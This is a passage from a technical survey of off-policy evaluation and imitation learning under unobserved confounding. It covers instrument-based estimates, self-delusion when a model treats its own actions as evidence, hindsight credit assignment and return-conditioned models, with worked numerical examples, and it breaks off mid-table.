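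Xu and colleagues extend this method to long sequences of decisions. They weight each value of the instrument so that the weighted records imitate the new policy:

weight when the room is open = (π(treat) − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of treatment when the room is open and closed, and the two weights add up to 1. For "treat everyone" the weights are 3.83 and −2.83, which give an estimate of 66%. The estimate for "treat no one" is 53%. If the room had less effect on who got treated, p₁ − p₀ would be smaller and the weights would be larger in magnitude.

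The real-world application is a video platform that advertises an app. The action is showing the advert, and the hidden variable includes rival companies' bids for the same space. The instrument is whether the platform itself chose to bid.

The analyst can check that an instrument changes the action, but the other assumptions are harder to verify. If the extra room's staff also raised every patient's survival by 5 points, the estimated benefit of treatment would rise from 13 points to 47. The method also assumes that the hidden variable doesn't change the size of the treatment's effect. The medical example breaks this assumption, because treatment helps severe patients by 20 points and mild ones by 10. The room mostly affects whether mild patients get treated, so the estimate is slightly too low.

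| Method | Result | What the record can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity bounds | A range | That the true Γ is no larger than the assumed one |
| Bounds for one decision | Often a narrower range | That hidden information affected no other decision |
| Bounds for endless processes | A range | That past actions didn't influence the hidden variable |
| Proxies | A single estimate | That the proxies reflect all the hidden information and have no forbidden effects |
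| Instruments | A single estimate | That the instrument affects outcomes only through the action and is unrelated to the hidden variable |

### Learning a policy from confounded records

Most of the work above evaluates a given policy, but recent research also tries to learn a good one. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the video game Pong. An expert player hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner trained on the expert's play without seeing the opponent's position overestimates how effective centre shots are.

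Their method, Causal DQN, assumes the worst about everything the records don't show. For an action a, it combines what happened when the demonstrator chose a with the lowest reward and worst next state that might have followed in the other cases:

Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) × [recorded reward + γ × value of the next state] + P(not a | s) × [lowest reward + γ × value of the worst state]

The method consistently beat the standard version of the same algorithm on twelve Atari games in which the learner saw less of the screen than the demonstrator did. But a policy that looks best in the worst case isn't always the best policy. In the medical example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% for treating and 0.5 × 0.74 = 37% for not treating, so the method would withhold treatment. Its guarantee still holds, because actual survival would be 50%, which is above 37%.

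A different approach uses the best case as a potential, so that errors affect only the speed of learning. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, applied this idea to simulated robots. They removed sensor readings from the learner that the demonstrator had used, such as the angle of a joint, in 18 different settings. In the results, 1 is the score of a learner without shaping:

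| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Potential from best-case bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Potential from conservative Q-learning, which ignores confounding | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Potential from a learned reward (T-REX), which ignores confounding | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No shaping, but a network with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The potentials that ignored confounding did slightly worse than no shaping. The network with memory had the highest mean because it did extremely well in a few settings, several of which hid a speed. A learner can work out a missing speed from successive positions, which may explain those results. No method learned to hop well when all four of a hopping robot's position readings were hidden.

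For single decisions, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula for the narrowest bounds that the marginal sensitivity model allows. Earlier methods used looser bounds, which can make a learned policy too cautious.

Jin and colleagues applied a similar method to two American social programmes. In a job-training study, a standard method recommended training for nearly everyone. As the assumed confounding increased, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but lower past earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, the standard method would have enrolled no children, while theirs gave priority to children whose families had low incomes and whose mothers had less education. The assumption about confounding can therefore change the policy, but these results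 don't show which policy would have worked better.

In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine instruments and proxies from different datasets when no single dataset is enough, and choose a policy that does well under the remaining uncertainty. They warn that without such adjustments, a policy learned from hospital records may copy the withdrawal of treatment from patients who have moved to comfort care. It could then recommend withdrawing treatment from patients who still need it.

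### When the bounds are too wide

A common objection to sensitivity analysis is that valid bounds are often too wide to show which option is better. With no limit on Γ, the ranges for two treatments always overlap when the outcome is survival or death, whatever the record contains. Even with the correct Γ of 9, the ranges in the medical example overlap, at 25–69% for one policy and 41–86% for the other.

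Better mathematics can narrow some ranges, as the sepsis simulation showed, but the bounds in the medical example are already as narrow as the record and Γ = 9 allow, so narrowing them further requires new data or new assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wide range as a reason not to trust the evaluation until someone collects data that resolves the confounding. Kallus and Zhou likewise recommend using their bounds to decide whether to investigate further or pay for a randomized trial, not to replace one.

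A developer can also compare each new policy with current practice, and Hess and colleagues adapt their method to do this. The hospital knows that its doctors save 59.5% of patients. Since both new policies might do worse than that, a cautious developer would leave the doctors in charge. This is better than choosing the policy with the higher lower bound, which would mean treating no one. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that social programmes let some people choose for themselves whether to take part, because their choices can use private information that the policymaker doesn't have.

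Under current practice, some patients still die who would have survived if everyone were treated. A randomized trial with about 170 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 65% and 50% survival, which can't be determined from even a million confounded records.

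## Models that take their own actions as evidence

In the hospital example, doctors knew how ill each patient was, and their unrecorded knowledge misled an analyst who tried to evaluate a new policy. Unrecorded knowledge can also cause errors when a model imitates the experts in its records. The model correctly learns that an expert's choice is a clue to what the expert knew. When the model later makes its own choice, it updates its predictions in the same way, even though that choice is not a clue to what an expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this an auto-suggestive delusion.

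### The prize-or-frog problem

The main example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model's training records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

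P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

So P(prize | a) = 1 for either box. This is a correct prediction about the expert, who never finds a frog.

When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random because the experts opened each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds a prize, but half the time the box holds a frog.

The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice was equally probable wherever the prize was, and the choice leaves the probabilities of θ unchanged:

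P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(prize | θ, a) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The same correction applies after the model sees what is in the box, o:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The formula should drop the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have made this choice. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the formula correctly puts the prize in box 2 without this term, but assigns zero probability to both boxes with it, because an expert who knew θ would never find a frog.

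Dropping the term is correct only if the prize was in place before the choice. Suppose instead that a host secretly puts the prize in whichever box the player picks. The choice then determines where the prize is, so P(prize | do(a)) = 1. Both games produce identical records, so a model can't learn which formula to use from the records alone, without information about what causes what.

### How this differs from confounded estimation

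Ortega and colleagues distinguish these delusions from ordinary observational confounding. Both involve the difference between P(outcome | a) and P(outcome | do(a)), but the mistake happens at a different point. In the hospital case, the record omitted severity, and including it would have solved the problem.

In the prize-or-frog problem, a model could have the exact joint probabilities of θ, a and o, and so predict experts perfectly, but still make the error. Its predictions become wrong only when it treats its own choice as an expert's. Predictor-policy incoherence is also a misuse of correct predictions, but the mistake is about who will make the later choices rather than hidden facts about the present.

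### Sequences of decisions

A model that makes many choices can become increasingly certain of something false. Ortega and colleagues show this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms. One of five arms pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model receives the pulls and payouts, but not which arm is best.

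If an expert pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. If the model instead pulls arm 3 at random, gets nothing, and counts both the pull and the result as evidence, the odds double and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. The model should count only the result, which lowers the probability to 8%.

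The correct rule drops the action term at every step:

P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × … × P(oₜ | θ, aₜ)

The observations remain ordinary evidence because the environment produced them and they depend on θ. The actions still matter for interpreting the observations, since a payout from arm 3 means something different from a payout from arm 1, but the model's choice of arm 3 is not itself evidence about θ.

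The model chooses its next action by averaging over what the expert would do for each θ, weighted by these probabilities. Equivalently, it can draw one value of θ at random from them and act as the expert would if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using good ones. The model tries different arms while it is uncertain and switches less as payouts accumulate. Ortega and colleagues explain that this method converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

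They ran each rule three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. One of these pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and received only five payouts. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs came to favour the best arm and together pulled it 14 times out of 15 in their last five rounds. This is the paper's only experiment, and it uses exact probabilities, not a trained model.

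### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

A trained model only predicts what comes next, so nobody can simply delete a term from its calculations. It has to learn different predictions for histories that look the same. For example, consider 1,000 tasks in which an expert pulled arm 3 first, and 1,000 in which an uninformed model did:

| | Expert pulled arm 3 | Model pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
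| Arm 3 is the best arm | 600 | 200 |
| The pull paid nothing | 450 | 650 |
| An expert would pull arm 3 next, after no payout | 120 of 450 (27%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |

Ordinary imitation teaches the model to repeat arm 3 with probability 27%, but the right figure after its own pull is 14%. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches the right figure:

1. Draw a task at random and tell the expert, but not the model, the hidden θ.
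2. Have the model predict the expert's next action and then take an action drawn from its own prediction.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done, and penalize the model if it gave that action a low probability. Nobody carries out the expert's action, so this is the counterfactual signal.
4. Let the environment respond to the model's action, and penalize the model if it gave the actual result a low probability. This is the factual signal.
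5. Add the model's action and the result to the history, and repeat.

The method works because the model chooses its training actions without knowing θ, so the expert's answers, averaged over many tasks, match the right-hand column of the table. Ortega and colleagues prove this for models flexible enough to represent the solution but don't test the method.

The expert must be available throughout training. With recordings alone, the method fails as soon as the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have been acting on a different θ. Ortega and colleagues call this an open problem and point out that even recordings of every possible sequence wouldn't solve it.

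DAgger, an older imitation method, also asks an expert what to do in situations the learner reaches. It does this because the learner's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations. That problem shrinks as the learner predicts the expert better, but the delusion remains even when the predictions are perfect.

### When the delusion disappears

No delusion arises if the model can see everything the expert used. The delusion is also negligible if observations quickly reveal the hidden information θ. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* that the delusion depends on whether most of the evidence about θ comes from the environment or from the expert's choices. It is worst when the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy.

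In the bandit example, pulling an arm raises the odds that it is the best one by a factor of 6, and a failure lowers them by a factor of 3, so even an arm that fails looks better after each pull. If the best arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of 9, and the model would eventually abandon a bad arm. The effects of a pull and a failure cancel out when the payout rates are about 86% and 14%.

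A more skilled expert makes the problem worse. If the expert pulls the best arm 95% of the time, each pull raises the odds that the pulled arm is best by a factor of 76, and the best arm would have to pay out almost 99% of the time to correct a wrong guess.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found this kind of sharp boundary when they varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback. On one side of it, a learner that treated its own arm pulls as if the expert had made them chose an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely. It was right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 steps. A learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

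### Imitating experts who know more

Sometimes an imitator fails only because it lacks information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage. Drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show them. In a simple numerical version, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's visible behaviour earns 0.5 on average. This version has only one decision, so the learner has no earlier actions of its own to misread.

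Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when knowing the causal structure is enough to guarantee that an imitator can match the expert. The imitator must observe a set of variables that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the reward, apart from the action's own effects. Using more variables can make imitation worse. In a simulated driving problem, a learner that used only the speed of the car in front nearly reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards. One that also used the braking of a car to the left did not, because hidden weather conditions affected both that braking and the reward. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to sequences of decisions.

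When a task involves several decisions, a learner can use its history to infer what the expert knew, but this can also lead to delusion. Vuorio and colleagues describe drivers who slow down because a forecast warned them of invisible ice. A self-driving car without the forecast might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. Swamy and colleagues cite several driving studies in which learners with access to their history just repeated their last steering or braking action.

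Swamy and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. An ordinary imitator performed worse when given the last five steps of history than when given only the current state. A learner trained with DAgger didn't decline sharply when given the same history, which eventually helped it predict the expert's actions.

Vuorio and colleagues confirmed that the delusion appears in trained neural networks. On the five-armed bandit, a network with memory learned almost exactly the policy that treats its own pulls as evidence, and it did much worse than the expert. They then developed a method that doesn't need to question the expert during training. The learner explores the environment, and one network learns to infer the hidden θ from how the environment responds. The learner's actions don't depend on the true θ, so the network can't use them as clues. They then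 apply this network to the expert's recordings and train a policy to copy the expert, given what the network inferred.

| Task | Hidden from the imitator | Result of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit | The best arm | Matched the correct interventional policy |
| Lunar lander | Which of two controls fires which engine | Beat ordinary imitation |
| Running robot | The exact target speed | Beat ordinary imitation |
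| Four-legged robot | The exact location of the goal | Beat ordinary imitation |

The method matched DAgger on two of the last three tasks and came close on the other. It needs access to the environment and assumes that the hidden information stays the same throughout an episode. That would be a poor assumption for a long drive where only some stretches are icy. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many, infinitely long recordings that keep returning to every combination of state and action.

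### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert after the initial training. In their game, a player opens a lock by flipping one of 15 switches per turn until all of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game. The other five are random, and only the experts know them, so an expert needs at most 15 moves. A model trained on the experts' games can learn the ten fixed digits. It also learns that the lock opens when an expert finishes setting the other five switches, but it has no way to determine which of their 32 possible settings is right.

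The researchers trained a small transformer on the experts' games, had it play, marked its failed attempts as failures, and trained it further on the results. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability.

| Training | Delusion measure | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then the model's own attempts | 0.18 | 17.1% |
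| Random play only | Not reported | 0.05% |

A model that was certain of an event would have a divergence of 1.39 if the event's true probability were 25%, and 0.18 if it were about 84%. The extra training therefore made the predictions far more realistic but barely improved the play. Flipping each of the last five switches once tries only six of the 32 settings, which would open about 19% of locks. To open more, the model would have to learn to keep searching.

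Training the model on its own attempts corrects its predictions because its flips don't depend on the hidden digits, so the share of its attempts that succeed estimates P(success | do(a)). Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining on exact data of this kind removes the delusion. This works only if the attempts have real outcomes and the game draws the hidden digits independently of what the model does.

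### Do delusions explain hallucination?

Ortega and colleagues suggest that language models delude themselves in the same way. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that someone named Maxwell wrote a research paper. Suppose the guess has a 20% chance of being right, but people who name an author in writing are right 95% of the time. Once the model has written the name, it continues as though Maxwell were 95% likely to be the author, and it may invent details that fit.

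Recent experiments confirm that a model's earlier output affects its later output, but not always because the model takes that output as evidence about a hidden fact. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total by looking up numbers in a list, and planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. This fits the theory's prediction that scale alone doesn't help. But the prompt contained all the facts that the task needed, so the models had no hidden fact to infer, except perhaps how careless whoever wrote the earlier answers was. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing a pattern, as they do when a prompt contains examples.

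The same study found that Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at a task and not just to continue a text, which would fit the remedy Douglas and colleagues propose. Or it may be because the models' earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so they worked out each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also helped ordinary models, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

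Bandit experiments are closer to the original argument. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters tended to repeat its most frequent past action even when that action earned little reward. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly avoided this. That difference is hard to explain if the cause is a delusion that better prediction can't fix. The larger model still explored too little because it favoured whichever action had earned the most reward so far, so repeating an action doesn't prove that a model has the delusion. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that both imitation and reinforcement learning improved models' overall results on bandits, but also made the models more likely to stop exploring too early.

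Other work points to different causes of confident mistakes. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call false answers that a model gives with high confidence "delusions" and link them to noisy data and the way training proceeds. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a model moving through a maze it could see in full. In three failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved towards the wall anyway, so a false inference can't explain those mistakes.

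Researchers also disagree about whether training with human feedback removes the problem. Esanu argues in *Scrutinizing the foundations* that it reduces errors without addressing the underlying confounding, while Douglas and colleagues expect delusions to fade as a model trains on its own outputs. The answer probably depends on the feedback. If a checker knows who wrote the paper, training can teach the model how often its own guesses are right. Without such a check, adding a model's text to its training data will only reinforce its delusions, as Ortega and colleagues warn.

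The evidence so far shows that a model's own text can influence it too strongly, but not that hidden confounding is the main cause. A more direct test would put the same sentence in a model's history, once as its own guess and once as a statement from someone who knew the answer. A model without the delusion would rely on the sentence less when it was its own guess.

### Using predicted success as a reward

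A developer might ask a model trained on experts how likely an action is to succeed, and use the answer as a reward for a new policy. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a deluded model, but the likely result follows from the formulas above:

predicted success = Σ_θ P(θ | a) P(success | θ, a)

actual success = Σ_θ P(θ) P(success | θ, a)

In the prize-or-frog problem, predicted success is 1 for both boxes. The true probabilities are also equal, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong box. But suppose the player can look inside a box before choosing, for a penalty of 0.1, and a few experts in the records did so. Looking has a predicted value of 0.9, which is correct. Guessing has a predicted value of 1 but a true value of 0.5, so the new policy wrongly learns to guess. For a language model, the equivalent would be a reward that is higher for stating a guess than for looking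 up the answer.

The bandit gives a worse result. Suppose the policy has pulled arm 3 once and received nothing:

| Next pull | Predicted chance of a payout | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 again | 62.5% | 28.8% |
| A different arm | 52.3% | 36.5% |

The predicted chance for arm 3 is 55% before the failure and rises afterward, because an expert who pulled the same arm twice would probably have had a good reason. A policy trained on these predictions would learn to repeat its failures. As in the hospital example, the error depends on the action, so potential-based shaping does not protect against it.

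The developer could instead use actual payouts as the reward, or retrain the predictor on the policy's own attempts, as in the padlock experiment. In the prize-or-frog problem, a retrained predictor would assign a guess a value of 0.5, so the policy would learn to look first. With enough varied attempts, its predictions of the next payout would also stay correct as the policy changed, as long as the predictor receives the same history as the policy and no version of the policy has access to θ. Predictions of success at the end of a longer task would still depend on which version of the policy makes the remaining choices.

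## Credit assigned by looking back from the outcome

The scores in earlier sections start from an action and average what followed it. Other methods start from the outcome and estimate how likely each action was, given that outcome. For example, coin-tossers open half of their games with a heart, but two-thirds of the games they win started with one, so opening with a heart seems to have helped them. Like ordinary averages, this kind of score depends on the collector's later choices. Some versions also credit actions for results that were due to luck.

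### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define h(a | s, z) as the probability that the policy took action a in state s, given that the return turned out to be z. The policy in training produces the episodes itself, so π and β are the same policy here. Bayes' rule gives:

h(a | s, z) = π(a | s) × P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

Rearranging this gives the ratio that the method uses:

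π(a | s) / h(a | s, z) = P(z | s) / P(z | s, a)

The next step is to multiply each return Z by this ratio and average over the episodes in which the policy took action a. The probability P(z | s, a) cancels, which leaves the state value:

E[Z × π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z) | s, a] = Σ_z z × P(z | s) = V^π(s)

The ordinary average of Z over the same episodes is the action value. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

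A^π(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) × Z | s, a]

The factor in front of Z is positive if the action made that return more likely and negative if the action made it less likely. If every action was equally likely to lead to the return, the factor is zero and the action gets no credit.

In the three cards game, a third of the coin-tossers' wins started with a diamond, so h is 1/3 and the factor is 1 − (1/2)/(1/3) = −1/2. They win a quarter of the games that start with a diamond, and lost games add nothing because their return is 0. The advantage of a first diamond is therefore −1/2 × 1/4 = −1/8. For a first heart, h is 2/3, the factor is +1/4 and the advantage is +1/8. Both results equal the coin-tossers' own advantages.

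The same 1/3 appeared earlier as the probability that a model trained on winning games opens with a diamond. That model chooses its actions according to h, whereas Harutyunyan and colleagues use h only to assign credit.

Suppose a new player still tosses a coin for the first card but always finishes with two diamonds. A first diamond now always wins, so h rises to 2/3 and the advantage becomes +1/4. If a developer collected this player's games but kept the old h, every win after a first diamond would still have a factor of −1/2. There would be four times as many of these wins, so the score would fall from −1/8 to −1/2, even though a first diamond is now the better opening.

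With exact probabilities, the method gives the same answer as ordinary averaging, so the reason to use it is to learn from fewer episodes. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe another version that conditions on later states instead of the return, so an episode that started with one action can help estimate the values of the others. They tested both versions on small problems. In one, the first choice affected only the final reward, and random rewards arrived in between. The state version handled this noise best. The return version did about as well as a standard method, because it also had to learn the distribution of the noise.

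The derivation also requires that every action can produce every possible return. Suppose a player chooses once between a sure payoff of 1 and a 20% chance of 2. The gamble is worth 0.4 on average. If the player picks each option half the time, the state value is 0.7 and the gamble's advantage is −0.3. But only the gamble can return 2, so h is 1 for that return and the formula gives 0.2 × (1 − 1/2) × 2 = +0.2. The gamble never returns 1, so averaging over its returns leaves out the sure payoff's contribution to the state value.

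This error can change what a policy learns. If the policy takes the sure payoff with probability p, the formula scores it at 1 − p and the gamble at 0.4p. The gamble scores higher once p is above 71%, so training would stall there, with an average payoff of 0.83 instead of 1. Another formula from the same paper avoids the problem by averaging over all episodes, whichever action came first:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Z × h(a | s, Z) / π(a | s) | s]

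With an even split, 10% of episodes return 2, and each has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The gamble's value is therefore 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, which is correct.

### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays badly in a football match but wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. A standard algorithm would reinforce everything Alice did. Suppose her team wins 90% of matches with a strong teammate and 10% with a weak one, and the two are equally likely. Before the match, Alice's chance of winning is 50%, so a win counts as 0.5 better than expected. After the match, she knows that Megan is strong, so the same win is only 0.1 better than expected.

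The method compares the return with a value that includes such hindsight information, Φ:

advantage estimate = Z − V(s, Φ)

Mesnard and colleagues prove that this doesn't bias learning if Φ is independent of the action, given the state. The estimate's variance is also never higher than without Φ. In the football example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

Independence matters because the action is part of what the method assesses. If Φ reveals that the first card was a diamond, the coin-tossers' expected return is 1/4. Their actual return after a diamond is also 1/4 on average, so the advantage estimates average zero. The same happens after a heart. The learner would therefore estimate that its choice made no difference, a result Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

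From the point of view of the action being scored, the agent's own later actions count as luck. In the card game, Φ could be the second and third cards, because coin-tossers choose them without regard to the first:

| Second and third cards | Share of games | Expected return | Advantage of a first diamond | Advantage of a first heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diamonds | 1/4 | 3/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
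| Anything else | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| Average | | 3/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 |

If a player opened with a diamond and then wasted it, the method treats that player as unlucky. The average is still the coin-tossers' advantage, but the first row also contains the correct scores for a player who always finishes with diamonds.

This choice of Φ would not work for a player who plays later diamonds only after a first diamond, because the later cards would then reveal the opening. Mesnard and colleagues give a more general formula that corrects for what Φ reveals about the action, using a ratio like the one in hindsight credit assignment. The formula fails if Φ rules out an action that the policy might have taken.

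In practice, a neural network learns Φ as a summary of the whole episode. A second network predicts the action from this summary, and training penalizes the summary if it makes the prediction more accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that working out what would have happened in one episode normally requires a full causal model of the environment. Mesnard and colleagues avoid needing such a model by keeping only information that the action didn't affect.

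The method was tested on a game in which an agent can pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. In the harder version, the apples in an episode are all worth 1 or all worth 10, and this variation hides the small benefit of taking the key. A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The new method learned much faster and also beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment. In a simpler test with very little noise, it did slightly worse than the standard algorithm because its summary still revealed something about the action. It did much worse when the penalty for revealing the action was weakened.

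### Hindsight-DICE

Learned estimates of h cause a practical problem because dividing by a small probability gives a very large ratio. In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) found that the ratio π/h varied from 0.006 to 4.0 in a single position of a simple grid game, and that training with these ratios was erratic.

Their method adapts the state-ratio technique from off-policy evaluation to estimate the ratio without dividing one probability by the other. One network learns a ratio that involves the action and the return together, and a second predicts how likely the return was. The product of the two outputs estimates π/h. In the same grid position, these estimates varied only from 0.014 to 0.139.

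The method beat both a standard algorithm and direct division on most tasks where the whole reward arrived at the end, including a lunar lander and a simulated humanoid. It roughly matched the standard algorithm on two other robots. But its estimates are biased. By default, both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their product can't exceed 1, but the true ratio for a first diamond in a winning game is 3/2. The method would therefore give the diamond credit for the win instead of blame. Clipping the direct ratio to the same range did worse on most tasks, so this limit doesn't explain the whole improvement.

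Hindsight-DICE still measures the current policy, so Velu and colleagues reset the extra networks after every policy update. In two tests, however, updating these networks much less often than the policy made almost no difference, perhaps because the networks then had more data to learn from. Velu and colleagues expect the method to work poorly when the return is always 0 or 1, as it often is for answers to maths problems, because such returns may be too uniform for h to differ much from π.

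### Asking a model for a high return

The Decision Transformer and similar models choose actions directly from hindsight probabilities. They are trained as described earlier, except that the developer labels each recorded action with the total reward that followed it, not just a win or a loss. To use the model, the developer asks for a high total reward and lowers that target as rewards arrive. *RvS* (2021) describes a wider family of methods in which the target can also be a goal to reach.

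Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that with unlimited records the model learns h for the collecting policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes h as the collecting policy reweighted towards actions that led to the target return.

Suppose the records contain the choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a 20% chance of 2. If the developer asks for a return of 2, the model always gambles, because it copies the collectors who received 2, all of whom gambled and were lucky. It earns 0.4 on average. This would happen even if the collectors took the sure payoff 99% of the time, and more records wouldn't help. This error is different from predictor-policy incoherence because it involves no later choices.

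Asking for 1 would solve this problem, but the developer would have to know that 1 is the best achievable average. Sometimes a model falls short even when asked for the best achievable average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles, one of which returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the collectors chose evenly among the three, a third of the episodes that returned 1 came from this gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

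In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target reward produces the best policy. With one choice of numbers, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 90% and a bad one with probability 10%, but the policy that collected the data takes the good action only 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 picks each half the time. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the best policy.

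### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the model comes close to the target return under three conditions:

- The collector reached the target return with probability at least α from every starting state.
- Each action has a fixed result, except with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is at most:

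ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ten steps, ε = 0.1% and α = 10%, this is 1.2 out of a possible 10. With α = 1%, it is 10.2, which is above the maximum, so the guarantee is useless. With no chance events after the start (ε = 0), the model reaches the target exactly, however rare the target was in the records.

In the version of the card game where a first heart wins exactly when the second card is also a heart, a model trained on the coin-tossers' wins always wins. It still opens with a heart two times out of three, but it then always plays a second heart. The collector still influences the opening, but this no longer causes any losses.

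These results assume unlimited records. Even if the environment has no randomness, a collector may take the best action too rarely to record an episode that uses it at every step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where learning from outcomes takes about 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. A method that learns values needs only enough examples of each individual step.

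The collector's later behaviour can also hide a good route. Suppose some recorded episodes go from room A to room C, but the collector always makes the wrong choice in C when it came from A. Other episodes go from room B to C and succeed. A method that learns values can combine the path from A to C with the right choice in C, which researchers call stitching. A model conditioned on success has nothing to imitate from A, because no recorded episode that started there succeeded.

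In these experiments, methods that learn values usually did better than return conditioning, especially in mazes that required stitching. Return conditioning did well when the policy that collected the data was good but not optimal. On a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, it beat one value-based method and roughly matched another.

### Replacing lucky returns with averages

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target gives no extra information about chance events. A return of 2 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes:

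1. A network groups the recorded episodes. Training rewards groupings that help predict the player's actions and penalizes those that help predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A model learns to predict actions from these averages instead of the actual returns.

In the choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that might pay 2, grouping outcomes by choice gives the gambles an average of 0.4 and the sure payoffs an average of 1. Asking for the highest average therefore selects the sure payoff. In the card game, grouping by all three cards gives three diamonds an average of 1 and any game that starts with a heart an average of 1/2. A model asked for an average of 1 would always play three diamonds, whereas one trained only on winning games wins two-thirds of the time.

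Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and on a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The best possible average is 1 in each:

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning, which learns values | ESPER |
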